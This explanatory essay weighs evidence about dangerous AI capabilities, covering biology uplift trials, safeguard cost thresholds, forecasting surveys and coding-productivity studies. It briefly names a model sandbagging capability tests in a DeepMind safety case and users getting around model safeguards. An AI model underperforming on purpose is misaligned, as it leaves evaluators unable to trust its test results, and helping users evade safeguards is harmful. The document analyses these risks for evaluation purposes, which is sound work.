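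For both abilities, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the ability in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability at the level that would matter in deployment. Among other problems, DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and the tests did not cover the tools and memory that a deployed model might have.

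They also questioned whether a model needs those abilities to cause severe harm. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That failure required no stealth, and a model with access to an important system might similarly cause severe harm without the abilities that DeepMind tested.

Barrett and colleagues gave three reasons for not reporting numerical ratios. The probabilities would have been highly subjective. The pieces of evidence overlapped and were not independent. The main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would transfer, and more exact arithmetic could not resolve them. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said the exercise helped their own thinking, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

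These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but verbal grades are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims with phrases such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 20% and another 3%, and a decision could depend on the difference. A range, such as "between 3% and 30%", would show the uncertainty and still let readers check whether any value in it would change the decision. If every value leads to the same action, the reviewers don't have to agree on a single value.

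It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

### How likely a danger must be before safeguards pay

A person can think that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability and still want safeguards, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. Safeguards are worth their cost if:

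Probability that the ability is present × loss averted if it is > cost of the safeguards

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 units if the model has the ability. They are worth using if the probability that it does is above 1/50, or 2%. In the earlier example, the probability was 7% after the strong null result, so the safeguards would avert an expected loss of 3.5 units. After the weak null result, they would avert an expected loss of more than 16 units. The evaluator should therefore want the safeguards in both cases, even though the strong null result lowered the probability much further.

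The threshold is low because wrongly clearing a model could do far more harm than wrongly raising an alarm. SecureBio makes the same point about biological tests.

The loss of 50 is easy to misread. It isn't the damage from a disaster, because a model could have the ability without anyone ever using it to cause one. It is the damage multiplied by the chance that someone causes it with the unprotected model, and then by the share of that risk the safeguards remove. For instance, a disaster costing 100,000 units, with a 0.1% chance of happening and safeguards that would prevent it half the time, gives:

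100,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 50

### Doubts about the figures

All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real values very precisely, so someone who wanted a particular answer could choose numbers that produce it. If the chance of a disaster were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the averted loss would be 0.5 units and the safeguards would not be worthwhile even if the model certainly had the ability. If the chance were 1%, the threshold would fall to 0.2%.

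The calculation is more useful for finding how large a loss would justify the safeguards. At a probability of 7%, safeguards that cost 1 unit are worthwhile if the loss they avert is above about 14 units. At 33%, the loss has to be above 3 units. People who can't agree on the size of the loss may still agree on whether it is above 14 units. If they can't, another capability test is unlikely to settle their disagreement, and they should study attackers and damage instead.

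Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can be included in the same calculation. Suppose the loss of 50 would build up evenly over two years, but an equally capable model with published weights appears after one year. Safeguards on the first model would then prevent only about 25 units of loss, and the threshold would rise to 4%. Safeguards would still be justified in the 7% case, though by a smaller margin.

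Resilience could matter more. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop some attackers whether or not they used AI. If screening removed 80% of the danger, safeguards on the model could avert only the remaining 10 units. The threshold would rise to 10%, and the 7% case would no longer call for safeguards. But the screening would have to be in place first, and according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, no US law or rule required it in February 2026.

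### Costs to legitimate users

A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some questions from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. If these refusals add 3 units to the cost of the safeguards, the total cost is 4 and the threshold rises to 8%. The safeguards would then be unjustified at 7% but still clearly justified at 33%, so the two null results, which led to the same decision before, would now lead to different ones.

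A developer can often keep its safeguards while blocking fewer legitimate questions. Righetti argues for introducing safeguards early, so that stress tests and customer feedback can help reduce wrongful blocks. The developer can also give verified researchers access that other users don't have. Transformer reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended this kind of tiered access for specialised biological design tools.

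The evidence needed also depends on the size of the intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose governments using exceptional powers to restrict what companies may release. A developer's own filter also inconveniences innocent people, but it is much narrower than a licensing system for all models and the developer can change it in an afternoon, so weaker evidence may be enough to justify it.

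### Releases that can and can't be undone

Righetti's plan for two trials a year assumes that a release is at least partly reversible. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards after a worrying trial, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

So when a release is reversible, a developer might prefer to wait for better evidence before paying for safeguards. Return to the 7% case, with 50 units of loss spread evenly over two years. A trial will report after six months, by which time a capable model without safeguards would have caused an expected loss of 12.5 units. If the trial is certain to detect the ability, and the developer then adds the safeguards immediately, the expected cost of waiting is:

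0.07 × (12.5 + 1) = 0.95

That is slightly less than the 1 unit lost by adding the safeguards now, so waiting is reasonable. But if the trial has 80% power, it misses a real ability one time in five, which leads to the full loss of 50 units. The expected loss from waiting then rises to about 1.5 units, even without counting false alarms, so adding the safeguards now is better.

Waiting also works badly if the safeguards don't exist yet. Righetti notes that recent filters for chemical and biological content probably took teams of engineers months to build, and recommends developing such safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary. A developer that started only after a bad result would have to withdraw the model or leave people exposed until the safeguards were ready.

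A released model can be withdrawn, though the process can be disorderly. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, US officials feared in 2026 that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide and later restored access. No government could have forced the withdrawal of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

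A developer publishing a model's weights has to decide once, before most of the field evidence exists. The loss also includes harm in every later year in which someone might combine the model with better tools. Both are reasons to set a lower threshold than for a hosted model, though publishing the weights may also bring larger benefits, which the calculation should include.

### How developers have used thresholds as a precaution

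Developers have often strengthened safeguards before the evidence was conclusive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic made two such judgements when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It kept the model under its AI Safety Level 3 protections and decided that the model did not need Level 4. It also said it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift. The same evidence can justify Level 3 but not Level 4 if the stricter safeguards cost much more. However, outsiders could not check that reasoning because, according to Transformer, Anthropic had not yet officially defined Level 4.

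A developer's threshold also depends on which kind of uplift it considers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models already greatly increase access to biological information, but that their effect on the whole chain of steps to a weapon is low and uncertain. It lists one 2026 model that kept a "High" classification even though its biological uplift was only "modest". A developer that waits for clear uplift across the whole chain will act much later than one that acts on increased access to information alone, even if both use the same 2% rule.

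Precautions can also attract suspicion. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and that some pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the delay of Mythos and very strict biology filters as costly decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions Amodei cites came at substantial cost, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

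A developer's decision to add safeguards reveals little about how likely it thinks the dangerous ability is. If the threshold for adding them is a 2% probability, a developer that puts the probability at 3% and one that puts it at 90% will both add them. A critic who shows that the ability is probably absent has therefore not shown that the precaution was a mistake. When developers announce safeguards without giving their probability estimate, they make it easy to mistake the precaution for a claim that the model has the ability.

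The same threshold applies to removing safeguards, except that it may be even lower. The developer has already paid to build them, so only the running costs and the burden on legitimate users still count. With a threshold of 2%, an evaluator who was at 43% after the proxy test would need field evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 to justify removing them. A null result from one trial with about 97% power could provide that, as could nine or ten independent null results from trials as weak as the one in the example.

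## Biology: strong test scores and a laboratory trial with no significant gain

The disputed claim is that AI provides uplift, meaning that someone with almost no laboratory experience is more likely to complete the work involved in making a virus if they have a leading AI model as well as the internet. Biology has unusually good evidence on both sides of this claim. Models have outscored experts on difficult written tests, but beginners who used them in the 2025 laboratory trial did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

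### What the written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio wrote them so that a web search would not turn up the answers. Expert virologists averaged only about 22%, and in 2025 o3 outscored 94% of experts. Models have improved considerably since o3. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models in 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

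In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. They considered the virology test much more informative than the two other common benchmarks because it targets the practical know-how needed to work with viruses. LAB-Bench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on biology research, includes a part where the model has to spot an error planted in a published protocol, but an attacker could simply look up the correct version. The third benchmark, WMDP, consists largely of textbook-style questions, perhaps because it was designed to help models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

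Ho and Berg think that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. Nearly every model that could help a novice would pass, but so would many that couldn't. By June 2025 models were close to the maximum on most public biology benchmarks, so evaluators learned very little from another pass.

Companies also run private tests, but outsiders often can't interpret them. Anthropic said that a fivefold gain in its weapons-acquisition trial of Claude Opus 4 would indicate significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would mean 125%, and Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went that high. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to the model, because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing ruled it out.

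### Novices with models at a computer

A model's test score doesn't show what a beginner can do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered many written questions over two months, using models for some and not for others. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models.

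The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain but means that novices with models got roughly three and a half times as many answers right.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. Novices with models also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but the experts did better on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The best model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, and models alone also beat novices with models on most of the other tests. Many novices evidently didn't get the models' best answers, or didn't trust them.

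The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models added little because every participant had been given the published paper describing the method, which reduced the task to reading it. The result is also less reliable because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if the explanation is right, the gain from a model depends heavily on how hard the key source is to find, and a test that withholds the source will overstate the gain for an attacker who already has it.

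The study has also attracted attention for finding that, in 89.6% of cases, participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes both people who never met a refusal and people who got around one.

### The trial at the laboratory bench

The 2025 laboratory trial required participants to do the physical work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and models without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked over the eight weeks. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

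The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
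| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest difference was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The p-value was 0.059, so if models had no effect, a difference at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was slightly larger and statistically significant. But the trial tested four individual tasks after the warm-up. Even if models helped with none of them, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.059 or lower would be about one in five.

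Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with models than without reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to reappear at every later step.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.) The estimated probability of any gain was 85.5%. Pooling makes the estimate more precise because the easier tasks had many more successes than the core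 sequence as a whole. But it assumes that AI help is broadly similar across tasks, and the results for cells and DNA suggest that it may not be.

The percentages also show that people with models lost their lead in assembling DNA. Fourteen of them produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of the fourteen completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine. Growing cells was a prerequisite for producing the virus, so anyone who produced the virus but didn't complete all three tasks must have failed to assemble DNA.

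### How much the null result counts

The lack of a significant result, taken alone, favors no effect over a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks by only about 1.5 to 1. It favors no effect over a tripling, which the trial had 73% power to detect, by about 3.5 to 1 (0.95/0.27).

The actual counts are more informative than the verdict. Nine people completed the core tasks, and four of them had models. The two groups were almost the same size, so if models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If models doubled the odds, each had about a 2/3 chance of coming from the group with models, and if models tripled the odds, about a 3/4 chance. There are 126 ways to choose four people out of nine, so the probability that exactly four had models is roughly:

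- No effect: 126 × (1/2)⁹ = 24.6%
- Odds doubled: 126 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 10.2%
- Odds tripled: 126 × (3/4)⁴ × (1/4)⁵ = 3.9%

Dividing the first figure by the others gives 2.4 to 1 against a doubling and 6.3 to 1 against a tripling. An exact calculation has to allow for the slightly unequal groups and for the fact that nobody can succeed twice. If ψ is the odds ratio and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, then:

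P(4 of the 9 had models) = C(77, 4) × C(76, 5) × ψ⁴ / Σ C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) × ψᵏ

The sum includes every k from 0 to 9. The three probabilities become 25.1%, 10.5% and 4.1%, and the ratios become 2.4 to 1 and 6.1 to 1.

| Effect of models on the odds | Weight of "not significant" against it | Weight of the actual counts against it | Probability after the counts, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
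| Doubled | 1.5 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 30% |
| Tripled | 3.5 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 | 14% |

The two middle columns describe the same data, so a reader should use only one of them rather than multiply them. The counts are stronger evidence than the "not significant" result, which covers many possible outcomes. With nine successes in total, the difference would have been significant only if at least eight came from the group with models. Seven would also have been "not significant", even though that result would have favoured a doubling over no effect by more than 3 to 1.

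The trial is weak evidence against a modest effect. The counts weigh only about 1.5 to 1 against the hypothesis that models raised the odds by half, so someone who already thought models helped novices a little has almost no reason to change their mind.

The same trial also gives some evidence that models helped people grow cells. Of the 77 people with models, 53 succeeded at this task, compared with 42 of the 76 without, an odds ratio of about 1.8. If the error in the log odds ratio is treated as normal, this result favours a doubling of the odds over no effect by about 4 to 1. That somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because growing cells was the task with the largest gain. But critics could cite the same paper as showing either that models help with laboratory work or that they don't, if they didn't say which outcome they meant.

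### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

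A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference. The same method as above gives about 2 to 1 in favour of a tripling of the odds. Combining this with the larger trial's 6 to 1 against would be wrong, because the task and the model were different, and experts helped participants who got stuck. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports three successes out of five without the model, but its account of the two attempts adds up to two.

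The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. The larger trial shows that a task can also be too hard. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, but both rates were near 6%, so a trial designed for 90% power ended up with low power. With a task whose success rate is closer to 50%, a trial could detect moderate gains with far fewer people.

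The pilot was more useful for showing how models fail. In an earlier version of the set-up, a model that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found that reading o1's long answers slowed their work. The researchers conclude that such studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance. Description can reveal what goes wrong, but a policymaker would still need a comparison of success rates to learn how much a model helps.

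In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This finding concerns written protocols rather than laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report among the few earlier studies of hands-on work. They describe those studies as small or short.

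### What forecasters expected

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. Those figures imply an odds ratio of about 2.7. The trial's counts are nearly five times as likely if models have no effect as if they have an effect of that size.

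The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, with median forecasts of 8% without a model and 16% with one. The virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%, but their forecasts implied the smallest effect from models, an odds ratio of about 1.6 compared with about 2.2 for the superforecasters. The virologists seem to have overestimated beginners much more than they overestimated AI, though a group of 17 is too small to be sure.

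The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The outbreak question covers far more than AI, including laboratory accidents and attackers who never use a model, so the fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% shouldn't be read as a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1 against the danger. The median alone doesn't show how much the forecasters changed their view of AI. If they had attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices with AI, a fall to 0.2% would mean they now considered that route negligible. If they had attributed most of it to AI, the same fall would be a mild revision.

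The fall may also have had other causes. The internet group did worse than expected, which is reassuring about novices with or without AI. The forecasters had seen one another's estimates, and no comparison group answered the second survey without learning the results. Rounding also matters with medians this small. A fall from 0.26% to 0.24% would look the same as one from 0.34% to 0.16% when rounded to one decimal place.

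Their answers about future trials are more useful, because they show what evidence would change their minds. If a repeat found that 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, their median outbreak estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. But they predicted that only 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, so these forecasts may be too low.

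### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques performed. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that the planners thought beginners could hardly learn without a teacher. Lack of hands-on skill must therefore have been a smaller obstacle than the planners assumed, at least for that task.

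SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience to stop them. The trial neither confirms nor refutes this, because although most participants failed, they had 156 hours, worked alone and could not study at home.

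Another explanation is that participants used the models badly, since many never uploaded an image. If so, heavier users would probably have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no significant link between success at growing cells and either the amount of text exchanged with models or the number of images uploaded. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use, and struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

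The evidence increasingly points to a simpler cause, which is that the models were often wrong. To assemble DNA, participants had to work out which fragments and materials to use, and the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has little chance of noticing such errors and may lose days before the experiment fails.

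Participants seem to have recognised the problem eventually. Between the second and the eighth week, those with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The null result may therefore lose relevance sooner, because developers can correct bad advice with a better model in a few months, whereas a lack of manual skill might remain a barrier through many generations of models.

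### What newer models may change

The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. DNA assembly was the task on which people with models lost their lead. If they had done as well on it as on the other core tasks, the main result might have been quite different.

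Better advice is a proxy for better laboratory results, because a participant also has to ask the right question, believe the answer and carry it out. Since the advice has improved, the 2025 results are weaker evidence about 2026 models than the weights above suggest, but the improvement doesn't show how large an effect a new trial would find. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study as models improve.

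Newer benchmarks are closer to daily laboratory work, and scores on one of them are much lower. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, uses 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. An AI agent receives the data the scientists had at the time and has to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

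The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. These scores probably somewhat understate the agents' ability, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that proved trivially easy and marked answers against the laboratory's decisions, although another choice might sometimes have been reasonable.

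OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a similar benchmark, introduced in November 2026, whose 100 tasks test whether agents can interpret raw experimental data. Charts and images from published papers, which many older benchmarks use, may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. Novices in the laboratory trial had to deal with these too, so scores on tests that use raw data might predict success at the bench better than scores on tests that use published figures. Nobody can check this until there are trials to compare the scores with.

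### Novices or experts?

Some critics of the trial think it should have studied experts instead of novices. Experts know what to ask, notice wrong answers and already have the manual skills, so they should benefit from a capable model sooner than novices. By the time trials detect a gain for novices, experts may have had a dangerous amount of help for years. The LabBench result fits this argument, since experts are much more likely to supply the one-sentence hint that the model needs.

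Past cases also give some support for concern about people with scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. A model that removes one specific obstacle for someone with such training could matter more than one that teaches a beginner basic laboratory skills.

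The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one American in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, that would be about 300 people in the whole population, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same danger.

That ratio is less implausible than it sounds. If a novice's chance of completing a real attack is one in 100,000, an expert's chance has to be only 1.5% to produce it. The calculation also assumes that malice is equally common in both groups and that their attacks would do equal damage, though an expert's attack might well do more. The dispute therefore depends on how close to zero a novice's chances are, and the trial can't be used to estimate that because it left out several steps of a real attack.

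Dividing people into novices and experts is also too simple. Half of the trial's "novices" were studying biological subjects, though few had spent much time in a laboratory. Many people fall between these novices and professional virologists, and a graduate with some practical experience who is good at using AI may be a more realistic concern than either group.

Developers have tested experts mainly on written work. In a 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised answer accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has reported larger gains in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. On a written virus-reconstruction task, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as experts with only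 the internet. In a later trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts who planned a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, but no plan was fully viable.

These results support the view that experts gain from models, and the gains seem to have grown. But writing a plan is only a proxy for carrying it out, and novices' large gains on written tasks did not carry over to the full laboratory sequence. Experts might carry over more of their gains because they can correct a flawed plan as they work. They might also gain less in the laboratory because they already know much of what the model would tell them.

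A laboratory trial of experts would be harder to run than one of novices. Luca Righetti of METR points out that experts are harder to recruit, that success in original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and that the work would need stricter oversight. Experts also differ widely in experience, so two small groups might be unequal from the start. A trial could address this by having each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, with half of them using the model first. Each expert's two results would then be compared, and a few dozen participants might be enough to detect a large saving in time.

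## Coding and AI research: rising test scores and smaller gains at work

Software offers something that biology lacks, which is a dated record of a great deal of real work done with and without AI. It also matters for safety. AI companies develop models largely by writing software and running experiments, so a model that is good at both could speed up the development of its successor, which could then speed up the next. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round would leave less time to check a new model before it helps to build another. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

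Developers have therefore set capability thresholds for this ability too. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

### What the tests show

The best-known proxy is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Recently, the horizon has doubled about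 every four months.

The newest figures are very rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update for METR, added much longer tasks.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

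Most of these tasks are also self-contained and easy to mark. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on the result. In its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

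### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial of coding tools, which ran from February to June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in models, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

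Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, which makes the result more trustworthy than a count of lines or changes, which AI can raise by writing longer code. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

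Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their findings. The projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers already knew them very well, which left less for a model to add. They thought the same tools might save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar code.

### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 that used newer tools and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant.

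The last column of the table shows how different these results are, using likelihood ratios that compare a 20% time saving with no effect. It applies the formula for an estimate with a normal error to the logarithm of the time taken, treating the intervals as 95% intervals.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI (interval) | Weight for or against a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | More than 10,000 to 1 against |
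| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 2.5 to 1 in favour |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 50 to 1 against |

A normal curve is unreliable so far from its centre, so the first figure means only that the developers' impression of a 20% saving was almost certainly wrong for those tasks. The two later results were both "not significant", but one somewhat favours a 20% saving and the other is strong evidence against one.

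That calculation takes the later data at face value, but METR doesn't. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

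Even a few such tasks can matter a great deal. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each and one that takes 20, for a total of 38 hours. AI saves 4% on the nine and cuts the long one to two hours:

9 × 2 × 0.96 + 2 = 19.3 hours

AI has nearly halved the total time. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will report a saving of 4%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task took, and some didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. It expects the selection problem to get worse as models improve. The people who gain most from AI may become impossible to recruit for a control group that works without it.

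### Twice as many changes at one company

Company records avoid the recruitment problem but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the shared code. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

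By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and estimated that output was 46% higher at the levels of AI use reached in April. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

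A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than the total, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But these figures don't measure how useful the added code was.

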